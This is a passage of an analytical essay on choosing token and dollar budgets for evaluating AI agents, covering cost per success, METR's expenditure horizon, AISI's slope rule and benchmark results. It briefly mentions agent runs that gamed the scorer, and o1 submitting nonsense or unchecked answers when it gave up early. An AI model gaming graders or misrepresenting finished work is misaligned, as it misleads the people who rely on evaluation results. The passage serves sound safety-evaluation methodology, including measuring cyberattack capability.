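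To find the lowest point in general, let *F*(*b*) be the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have spent *b*. A run with cap *b* costs on average the integral of the share still unfinished, so the cost per success is

$$v(b)=\frac{\int_0^b \big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx}{F(b)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{F'(b)}{1-F(b)}=\frac{1}{v(b)}$$

The left side is the chance, per extra dollar, that an unfinished run succeeds, and the right side is the average number of successes per dollar so far. A longer run is worth paying for while the left side is larger. In the example, raising the cap from $5 to $10 costs $400 and adds ten successes, or $40 per success, which is worse than the existing average of $24.70.

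One of Irregular's results suggests how much a lower spending cap can save. A model succeeded in 4.16% of its attempts to move through a network and exploit a known weakness. Each run cost $40.18 on average, so the expected cost per success was $965, but the successful runs averaged $7.15. If every successful run had cost $15 or less, a $15 cap would have brought the cost per success below $361.

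The minimum is a sensible budget for measuring value when a business has many similar tasks and can restart failed runs. It also suits measuring some kinds of danger. Irregular recommends cost per success for criminals with limited money who attack many systems, need only an occasional success and lose nothing when an attempt fails. In the example, spending $50 on short runs would be more dangerous than spending it on one long run. If the runs were independent attempts at a single task, ten $5 runs would have an 89% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% for a single $50 run.

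But the minimum is a poor budget for finding the most dangerous things a model can do. If the late successes in the example came from harder tasks, $5 runs might never solve them, however many were tried. An evaluator who stopped at $5 would conclude that those tasks were beyond the model. Raising the cap from $20 to $50 costs $390 per additional success, which is poor value on average but a trivial expense for an attacker who expects to steal $100,000. A long run also suits an attacker who can make only one attempt. AISI asks in its post for estimates of the capability ceiling, and performance at the cheapest point on the curve can be far below it.

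Evaluators also have to run models past the minimum to find it, and on hard tasks its apparent location may depend on a few successes. The minimum varies by model and set of tasks, so setting each model's budget at its own minimum would give up the equal comparison that made fixed budgets attractive. A common budget at or above the highest minimum would preserve the comparison, but some runs would be unproductive.

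### Tokens, dollars, hours and turns

Budgets that are equal in one unit are usually unequal in another. In Kassianik and colleagues' security puzzles, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash cost similar amounts per solution, $1.16 and $1.45, but GPT-5.5 used about 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash about 145. Most models gained little after 50 calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new puzzles after 800. A limit on turns would have penalised it for taking many cheap steps.

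Tokens are a steadier unit than turns, but a token from one model can cost far more than a token from another. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on nine benchmarks to find those on the efficient frontier, where no other model, or mix of models, gives higher accuracy for the same spending. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they measured spending in tokens, but in only one when they used dollars. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, against 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was on the dollar frontier in seven of nine benchmarks.

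The number of hours an agent takes matters to a user with a deadline, but it depends on the provider's servers as well as the model. Kapoor and colleagues left speed out of their comparison because they ran so many agents in parallel that limits on their access to the models could have distorted the timings.

Buyers care about dollar costs, but prices change. OpenAI has cut the price of its o3 model by 80% since release, so the same dollar budget now buys five times as many tokens. Under a dollar cap, a developer can therefore raise a model's score on the same test by lowering its price, without changing the model. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues accept this effect in evaluations for buyers, who benefit from the lower price, but advise against using dollar costs in scientific comparisons of models. They ask evaluators to publish input and output token counts as well, so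 that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Epoch had to make such a recalculation for its Erdős problems. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software priced its usage at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half Astra's. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had spent $545 to $572. On those figures, the official run used more than $35,000 of computation, and the reported $20,000 is closer to what 68 attempts at $300 would cost. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt at the real prices and removed the disproof of conjecture 1, which had cost $405, lowering Astra's score from three conjectures to two.

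When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. Astra paced its work by those figures. It might have worked differently with the correct ones, and the recalculation could not account for that.

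## The case for spending as much as a human expert would cost

A fixed cap gives an agent the same budget for a ten-minute task as for a month of work. Under cost parity, the budget grows with the length of the task. At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, a ten-minute task gets $25, an eight-hour task $1,200 and a month of 167 working hours about $25,000. The evaluator doesn't have to pick a cap, or raise it whenever new models can use more tokens. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, which would pay for four minutes of the researcher's time.

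An employer who can hire a person to do a piece of work for $1,200 has little reason to pay an agent more for the same result, unless speed matters. If the agent costs less, the employer can use it instead. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* similarly argues that agents probably can't automate experts' research if they do much worse than the experts with equivalent resources. Cost parity also excludes successes that nobody would buy, such as a repair that takes an agent $5,000 of attempts when a programmer would charge $100.

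Comparing agents with people may also help evaluators predict how an agent will perform on tasks they haven't tested it on. In a note of 24 July 2026 on measures of agent ability, METR points out that such predictions would be possible if the agent matched the same amount of human effort on every task. METR doesn't recommend one measure for all purposes, but it calls equal spending on humans and agents a natural choice.

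METR's time horizons don't tie the agent's budget to the human's cost. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR argues that this matters a lot if the agent is still improving when it has spent what a human would cost, but little if it stops improving well before then.

### What cost parity can mean

METR's note describes several ways to compare an agent's spending with a human's. These comparisons use *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), the scores the agent and the human reach by spending *x*, and the inverse *s*<sup>−1</sup>(*q*), the smallest expenditure that reaches a score of *q*.

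An evaluator can set the agent's budget for each task equal to the human's cost. This means choosing a target score *q*, finding out what a human spends to reach it, and giving the agent the same amount. The agent passes if

$$s_A\big(s_H^{-1}(q)\big)\ \ge\ q$$

METR mentions that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses targets that a human reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. If the human's time costs $150 an hour, an agent with the same budget would have $1,200 or $6,000 to reach those targets.

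Equal budgets limit what the agent may spend. To compare what it does spend, an evaluator can fix the score and divide the human's cost by the agent's:

$$\text{cost ratio}(q)=\frac{s_H^{-1}(q)}{s_A^{-1}(q)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the agent and the human cost the same, and a ratio of 5 means the agent reaches the score for a fifth of the human's cost.

The expenditure horizon is the largest common budget at which the agent still does at least as well as the human:

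$$\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$$

On a graph of score against money, this is where the human's curve overtakes the agent's.

METR also defines the largest saving against human labour. For every amount *x* that the agent might spend, the evaluator works out what a human would have cost for the same score and subtracts *x*. The largest difference is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\big\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x\big\}$$

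The expenditure horizon assumes that agents lead at small budgets and humans at large ones. METR found this pattern in RE-Bench, the machine-learning research tasks in its evaluation report. Agents beat experts at two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that can pick only the low apples on a tree. It picks them quickly, but a second, identical robot finds little left, while a person can still reach the higher branches.

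### The crossing and the largest saving

Suppose a company wants to make a program faster. A human improves it by 1% for every $2,500. An agent that spends *x* dollars improves it by 1 − exp(−*x*/1000) percent, so it makes quick gains at first but never reaches 1%. (All these numbers are invented, though the human's rate is METR's estimate for a real problem.)

| Budget | Agent's gain | Human's gain | Human's cost for the agent's gain | Saving | Cost ratio |
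|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.10% | 0.04% | $238 | $138 | 2.4 |
| $500 | 0.39% | 0.20% | $984 | $484 | 2.0 |
| $916 | 0.60% | 0.37% | $1,500 | $584 | 1.6 |
| $1,500 | 0.78% | 0.60% | $1,942 | $442 | 1.3 |
| $2,232 | 0.89% | 0.89% | $2,232 | $0 | 1.0 |
| $4,000 | 0.98% | 1.60% | $2,454 | −$1,546 | 0.6 |

The curves cross at about $2,232, which is the expenditure horizon. With the same budget as a human, the agent meets any target that costs the human up to that amount and fails any that costs more. But the most it saves is only $584, after spending $916.

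The two measures differ because the crossing compares total gains, while the largest saving depends on what the next dollar buys. To find the largest saving, set the agent's extra gain per dollar equal to the human's:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\,e^{-x/1000}=\frac{1}{2500},\qquad x=1000\ln 2.5\approx 916$$

Beyond $916, another dollar buys more improvement from the human than from the agent. The agent's total stays ahead until $2,232, but only because of its early gains. A company with $2,232 to spend would get a 0.89% improvement from either one alone. If it spent $916 on the agent and the rest on the human, it would get 1.13%, as long as the agent's work didn't make further improvements harder for the human to find.

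METR accepts that the saving better reflects an agent's economic value, but prefers the expenditure horizon because it is easier to describe and estimate statistically. In this example, the horizon is nearly four times the saving, so it would be a mistake to read it as the agent's value. The gap is smaller when an agent makes all its progress almost at once. If the agent gained 0.9% for its first $50 and nothing afterwards, the curves would cross at $2,250 and the largest saving would be $2,200.

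### Which wage, and which expert

The human's cost is an hourly wage multiplied by the hours worked, and evaluators have to estimate both. METR's $150 an hour corresponds to a salary of $300,000 a year. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets, used the median US wage for each occupation, which works out at about $54 an hour. Its experts averaged 14 years of experience, so the researchers think median wages probably understate what they would cost.

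*SUN* (2026) puts the cost of a person steering a robot by remote control at only $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. At that wage, an automated system for collecting robot demonstrations recovers its training cost and becomes cheaper than a person after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations, depending on the task. Doubling the wage would cut those numbers by more than half.

Even at the same hourly wage, the cost of a task depends on who does it. One repair to METR's code took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so at $150 an hour it would cost $12.50 if the maintainer did it and about $200 if the contractor did. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors' times predicted agents' success better than maintainers' times, which is a good reason to use contractors when measuring difficulty. But a company that employs the maintainer can save at most $12.50 by using an agent. An evaluator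 who gave the agent a $200 budget would be testing whether it could replace a contractor the company doesn't need.

Failed attempts raise the human's cost too. METR leaves them out of its task times, although only 286 of the 558 human attempts at its longer tasks succeeded. If the failures took as long as the successes on average, counting them would nearly double the human cost per success, and therefore the agent's budget at cost parity. Erol and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that a qualified expert almost never fails. They estimate pay and time from sources such as contest rules and tutoring rates.

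In open-ended research, most of the work may consist of failed attempts that leave no trace. METR tried to estimate how many hours people had spent making progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that added up to 9.8%. An AI judge's estimate, based on the code and the discussion around it, was about 37% lower. For one short change, the judge estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered spending 40, mostly on reading and experimenting.

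METR estimates that each 1% improvement takes a human about 16 hours, or $2,500, but thinks this is probably too low. One contributor also spent some 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas. That comes to 28 extra hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work per record that the two contributors reported. How much of that time an employer would have to pay for is debatable, but counting all of it could double the human's cost.

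### Experiments, checking and rework

Costs other than wages and tokens can determine whether a human or an agent is cheaper. In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of what most agents spent. METR left the contributors' computing out of the human cost. This made little difference, since one contributor had spent about $3,000 on computing over 18 records, or about $170 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour. Research on larger models can need far more expensive experiments. If a human and an agent both had to run $100,000 of experiments, replacing $1,000 of labour with $10 of tokens would reduce the total by about 1%.

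*La Agente Óptima* (2026) compares two series of chemistry experiments, one directed by an AI agent and the other by people. The agent's cost advantage depends heavily on which costs the comparison includes. Its series spent 43% as much on consumables, but after adding the cost of running the model, it was only 13% cheaper, at €203 against €233. The human total includes only about €3 beyond consumables, so it can't include a realistic amount for the researchers' time, and adding that would favour the agent. But a cost ratio is meaningful only if both sides reach the same result, and the agent's series achieved less. Its best yield was 58.8%, while the human series had reached 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on consumables as the agent's whole series.

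Someone usually has to check an agent's work as well. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model. That saving of at least 90% doesn't account for the cost of checking which results are correct.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured how much this matters for their 220 published tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's version, at a cost of $86. They assumed that the expert would use the model's work only if it was better than a human's, and would otherwise do the task from scratch. If *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of review, *H* the cost of human work and *w* the probability that the model's version is better, the expected cost of trying the model once is

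$$M+R+(1-w)H$$

They also calculated the cost of asking the model again until it produced something better than the human version. Each entry in the table is the cost or time of an unaided expert divided by the cost or time of using the model, so a value below 1 means that the model made things worse:

| Model | Preferred to human work | Cost: unchecked | Cost: one try | Cost: repeated tries | Speed: unchecked | Speed: one try | Speed: repeated tries |
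|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert before including the cost of checking and rework, and 1.18 times cheaper after including it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better. But if every result still needed an $86 review, even a free model whose work was always better than the expert's would be only 4.2 times cheaper.

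The calculation is biased against the models in some ways. It counts work as a failure whenever the expert doesn't prefer it to a human's, although graders most often described GPT-5's losing versions as acceptable but weaker. It also assumes that the expert learns nothing between tries, and it leaves out the cost of checking the human's work. But it also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing versions catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

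The same formula shows a problem with setting the agent's budget at the human's full cost, because trying the agent first saves money only if *M* + *R* is less than *wH*. Suppose a human charges $1,200 for a task, the agent succeeds half the time and a review costs $300. Trying the agent first then saves money only if the agent spends less than $300. If it spent the full $1,200, the expected total would be $2,100. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on the same budget as a human is therefore still far from being an economical replacement.

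### Errors in the human cost

METR acknowledges that its estimate of human costs could be far too high or too low, but gives two reasons why expenditure horizons are still informative. First, if the same proportional increase in spending gives every agent the same proportional gain, an error in the human cost changes all their horizons by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Second, agents' gains flatten out, so an error should change the spending at the crossing more than the improvement achieved there.

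METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on NanoGPT, using three values for the human cost of a 1% improvement. Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the improvement at the crossing:

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
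| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Both of METR's arguments hold up well between $2,500 and $10,000. The horizons roughly quadruple over that range, but Opus 4.8 stays ahead and the improvements hardly change. Both arguments fail at $1,000, where Opus 4.8's horizon is less than 4% of its value at $2,500, its improvement is about 90% smaller, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. METR describes the order as roughly preserved, which is fair because a $40 gap means little in such noisy data. But the test covers only two models on one problem, and it shows that overestimating the human cost can be much more damaging than underestimating it.

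When human costs are low, a small change in either curve can move the crossing a long way, because the two curves rise at similar rates near the start. In the invented example, the agent's first gains cost $1,000 per 1%. If the human could also deliver 1% for $1,000, the agent's expenditure horizon would drop from $2,232 to zero.

METR has reason to think its own error is in the safer direction, because its estimate leaves out hours that would raise the human cost. Evaluators who base their human times on newcomers to a codebase may overestimate that cost.

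### When the curves don't cross, or nobody can hire the expert

The expenditure horizon can't distinguish between agents that do better than people at every budget. Suppose a new agent gains 1% for every $1,000, however much it spends, while the human still needs $2,500. The curves never cross, so the horizon is infinite. The largest saving has no limit either, because each further 1% saves another $1,500. Both measures would also be infinite for an even better agent that needed only $500 for each 1%.

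The cost ratio still distinguishes the two agents, at 2.5 for one and 5 for the other. METR therefore considers it the most useful of these comparisons when agents outperform humans at every budget. Evaluators can also leave out the human and report the agent's cost per 1% improvement. METR adds that agents outperforming humans at every budget across AI research and development would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

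Some tasks, such as proving an open conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős, have no known human cost to compare with. Even when people have done the work, an employer may not be able to get more of it by paying a wage. Ten of the 38 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun produced 90% of the speedup, and a company offering $150 an hour might not find another person as good.

METR's argument for measuring in dollars is about an AI developer that can choose between paying researchers and paying for agents. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network may find no expert willing to help at any wage, so an expert's price doesn't limit what an agent would be worth to them. A criminal with $50,000 who expects a large ransom could reasonably pay ten times what a legitimate security tester would charge. If they had only $500, they couldn't afford the $6,000 budget for a run at cost parity on a 40-hour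 task.

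## The case for no fixed limit

An attacker who expects to steal millions has no reason to stop when the spending reaches an expert's wage. To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators need to know what it can do when someone tries hard. A success at any budget shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it ran out of tokens. A developer that mistakes a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

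The Last Ones is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it until the budget was at least 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could do it. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound whenever success is still rising at the end of the test.

### Enough tokens for success to level off

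METR tries to give agents more tokens than they can use productively, and checks after the runs whether any model had too few. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in November 2025, each attempt could use 32 million tokens, the highest budget METR had set until then. METR then calculated what the time horizon would have been at every smaller budget, counting unfinished runs as failures. The horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes at the full budget, and tokens beyond the first 5 million added only modestly to it. METR concluded that a higher budget was unlikely to help.

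Some models' curves jumped just before the token cap. METR's scaffold reminds agents to submit when they are about to run out of tokens, and some of those submissions are correct. With a larger budget, the reminder would come later, so the jump isn't evidence that more tokens would help.

Trying hard also means looking for a good scaffold. METR tested two besides its usual one, OpenAI's own Codex and a simple scaffold that summarised its history automatically. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimated horizon with Codex was below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

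A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that in half of them the agent had abandoned the task prematurely. It submitted nonsense, or a solution it hadn't checked, when it could have kept working.

### Why "no limit" needs a definition

A literally unlimited budget would give almost every model, weak or strong, a score of 100% on tasks with automatic checking. If an agent has any chance of success on each attempt, its pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. A language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any answer that fits within its length limit, including the right one.

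Suppose one model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task and another on one in a million. The first needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, and the second needs about 693,000. A score with no limit on tries would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone paying for the attempts. Blind search can also succeed without relying on the model's abilities. For example, an agent could open a six-digit lock by trying all million combinations, but this would mainly show that the lock allows that many tries.

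Practical versions of the view therefore include a stopping rule. In METR's note on measures of ability, evaluators report the score where the curve flattens or its slope falls below a chosen value. The blogger joelbkr similarly says in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that an AI has had "adequate" labour once it has spent enough tokens for its performance to plateau. Either rule gives a definite score only if performance does plateau. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports plateaus in every release period it covers, but AISI found many curves still rising at its largest budgets.

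Whether performance levels off also depends on what counts as one attempt. According to joelbkr, a single attempt typically levels off as it gets longer, while performance can keep improving with more attempts. But a scaffold can launch many short attempts within what the evaluator counts as one run, so the same model might plateau in one scaffold but not in another.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an extreme case of choosing among attempts. METR considered a hypothetical composite agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that this figure is much too high for an agent with one attempt per task, because it selects the luckiest agent after the results are known and may include runs that gamed the scorer. But an attacker who could reliably check results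 could make some of the same selection.

### AISI's slope rule

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI put a number on levelling off. They measure how much success improves over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}$$

Here *y* is the percentage of runs that succeed within a given number of tokens. Dividing by log<sub>10</sub>(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A slope below 1 counts as weak remaining growth.

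Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each, with a cap of 10 million tokens. By 5 million tokens, 310 of the 500 runs have succeeded, or 62.0%. By 10 million, 312 have, or 62.4%. The slope is 0.4 divided by 0.301, or 1.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the curve counts as still rising. With 311 successes instead of 312, the slope would be 0.7 and the curve would count as level.

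The rule is very sensitive to single runs, and more so in smaller tests. McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, which gave 60 runs per model in each condition. The table shows what one success in the second half of the budget does to the slope. It also gives the steepest true slope that would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with no late successes at all, if the runs were independent:

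| Runs | Slope with one late success | Steepest slope compatible with none |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 60 runs, the rule in effect only checks whether any run succeeded late, and even a flat result can't rule out a steep curve. It would take about 1,000 runs without a late success to be confident that the slope is below 1. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. McFadyen and colleagues call their limit a descriptive convention, and it works well enough for sorting curves into groups, but in a small safety test it would be weak evidence that a model had reached its ceiling.

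Performance could still improve somewhat even if the true slope is only 1. If each tenfold increase in spending per run kept adding one percentage point, going from $10 to $10 million would add six points.

### Flat stretches that mislead

An agent's score can level off as spending rises and then climb again, although METR defines a plateau on the assumption that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. This could happen in a suite where half the tasks take people one hour and the other half take 40 hours. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so the long tasks would need about 13 to 40 times as many tokens as the short ones. If the short tasks need 2 million tokens, the long ones would need at least 26 million. Evaluators with a cap of 10 million would see no improvement between 5 and 10 million and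 stop there. They could reduce this risk by choosing tasks of evenly spread lengths, or by making a few runs far beyond the apparent plateau.

Other limits on the run can flatten a curve. The agent in the earlier cost example used 10.15 million tokens in 100 turns. If the evaluators allowed only 100 turns, its curve would be flat from about 10 million tokens, even with a budget of 50 million.

Poor handling of a long history has the same effect. By its hundredth turn, that agent was rereading 200,000 tokens, the most that some of the models in McFadyen and colleagues' study can process at once. The run would have to end there unless the scaffold shortened the history, as the study's scaffold did whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens.

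To avoid paying for endless repetition, their own setup also ended a run when a separate model judged at least three consecutive answers to be equivalent. On the FrontierMath problems, when agents learned whether each answer was right, 65% of runs succeeded, 30% ended because of repeated answers and 5% ran out of tokens. A higher token cap alone could therefore have helped only that 5%. Some of the runs that ended for repetition might have found a new idea later, but the curve can't show this.

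The slope rule would make the opposite error with the late jump in METR's curves, counting it as continued growth although it came from a reminder. Evaluators therefore need to look at why runs ended as well as at the shape of the curve.

### Publishing the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a wide range of budgets rather than at one. The low end of the range shows what someone with little money could do with the model, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. If success is still rising at the largest budget, readers can see that the test has found only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues also advise comparing generations of models by running them all over the same large range under the same rules.

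A curve of success against inference compute needs to appear with the rules on whether models can resubmit answers and what feedback they get, because two evaluators using different rules could publish quite different curves for the same model and both be correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit further answers raised success by 25 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't.

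When a curve doesn't level off, METR suggests reporting how fast it rises. If success goes up by a steady number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, that number summarises the curve over the range tested. The rise can't continue forever, because success can't exceed 100%. For open-ended scores, such as how much faster an agent makes a program, METR suggests reporting the elasticity, which is the percentage change in score for each 1% change in spending. If doubling the budget always raised the score by 20%, the elasticity would be log(1.2)/log(2), or about 0.26.

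Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on reasoning models, also wants curves instead of single scores. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he argues that single scores obscure trends in capability and safety. He proposes updating benchmarks, and the frameworks in which developers set out their safety thresholds, to account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

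Brown (2026) says in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, that safety evaluations typically have budgets below $100, while a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on inference. If a model's success rate rose by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, the five increases from $100 to $10 million would take it from 20% in the evaluation to 70% for the state. Brown therefore wants safety evaluations to project performance at larger budgets than they test.

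He also sees expensive runs as an early warning, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. That would be a much faster fall than Erol and colleagues found for competition mathematics, where costs halved every 2.6 months. At that rate, a $1 million capability would still cost about $41,000 after a year and would take nearly three years to reach $100. Three years' notice would still be useful to people preparing defences.

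### Cost, time and decisions

Raising the cap makes every failed run more expensive. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the 60 that never succeeded cost $3,000 with a $50 cap and would cost $60,000 with a $1,000 cap. Testing 100 tasks once each at Brown's $10 million could cost $1 billion. AISI limits the expense by testing at several budgets and using very large ones only for the hardest tasks.

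Time may be harder to save than money. METR's usual evaluation of about 1,000 runs already takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need fixing. Brown asks his audience to imagine models that operate for months, and points out that the only way to be sure how one behaves after a month is to run it for a month. Running many copies at once finishes sooner, but he considers it a less efficient use of compute.

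A long enough test could still be running when the developer releases its next model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February, so a three-month test of the first would have ended around the release of the second. With tests that long, a developer would have to either delay each model until its test finished or let people use it for months before anyone knew what it could do in a long run.

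AISI is developing methods to forecast performance at high budgets from runs at lower budgets. This works only if the lower-budget runs contain enough information about how agents perform at higher budgets.

A curve also leaves the decision-maker without a single number. METR describes a way to get one by weighing the score against the money spent. In a simple version, *V* is the value of a success, *F*(*b*) is the share of runs that succeed with cap *b*, and *C*(*b*) is the average cost of a run:

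$$\max_b\{V\,F(b)-C(b)\}$$

In the same example, if a success is worth $100, the best of the listed caps is $10, with an average gain of $21 per run. If a success is worth $100,000, the best cap is $50, with an average gain of almost $40,000. Someone still has to decide whose gains to count, and a safety evaluator may not know what an attack is worth to the attacker.

AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by raising the token budget until the range of tasks the model can solve stops growing. Success rates might still rise with a larger budget as the model solved the same tasks more reliably, but a low score would no longer simply reflect a lack of tokens.

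Where evaluators stop depends partly on what they count as within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues require at least two successful runs, usually out of five, to exclude flukes. A task that the model solves 5% of the time would meet that threshold in only about 2% of five-run evaluations. An attacker who could safely retry the task 20 times would have a 64% chance of solving it at least once.

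## Do success rates stop rising as the budget grows?

The choice of budget changes an agent's score only on tasks where success keeps rising with spending. If agents stopped improving after a few dollars' worth of tokens, a fixed cap of $20, a budget equal to an expert's price and an open budget would all give nearly the same score. In recent tests, extra compute raised success rates far more on some kinds of task than on others.

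### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

In the broadest comparison, McFadyen and colleagues gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, unusually large budgets on five benchmarks. TerminalBench tests practical tasks in a command-line terminal, SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software, and HealthBench grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria. The other two are FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers also reused AISI's results from 71 short cyber tasks and from The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, bringing the total to 12 models.

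On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted each task five times with oracle feedback and five times without it. With oracle feedback, the model received a verdict of right or wrong after every submission, and the run ended once an answer was right. Without it, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In both cases, it could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself. The cyber runs all had oracle feedback.

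McFadyen and colleagues then compared success at their caps with success at the budgets other evaluators typically use. Those typical budgets are partly estimates, because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit, and for the two software benchmarks they had to convert limits on time or turns into tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
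|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, adjusts for how far each test's budget exceeded the typical one. The raw gains are misleading without this adjustment because HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold, while TerminalBench's grew by little more than a third. For each tenfold increase in tokens, TerminalBench scores were rising almost as fast as FrontierMath scores.

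McFadyen and colleagues conclude that success rates on software engineering benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. This conclusion fits SWE-Bench Pro much better than TerminalBench. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to TerminalBench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but its median limit is 15 minutes, so the typical budget for most tasks is much smaller. Still, a rate measured over such a short stretch is a poor basis for predicting success at 100 million tokens.

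Models differ widely around the FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam averages, with a spread nearly as large as the gain. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

### Which curves were still rising

By McFadyen and colleagues' slope rule, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the short cyber tasks were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens.

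Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate counted as still rising only without feedback, and Opus 4.6's only with it. One or two late successes can change whether a rate counts as still rising, so these differences may well be due to chance.

The Last Ones is much longer than the other cyber tasks. The agent starts with access to a small corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found large gains beyond 10 million tokens on attacks of this kind. The Decoder describes an AISI chart in which the performance of older models such as GPT-4o levels off early, while that of the newest models climbs steeply after the first million tokens.

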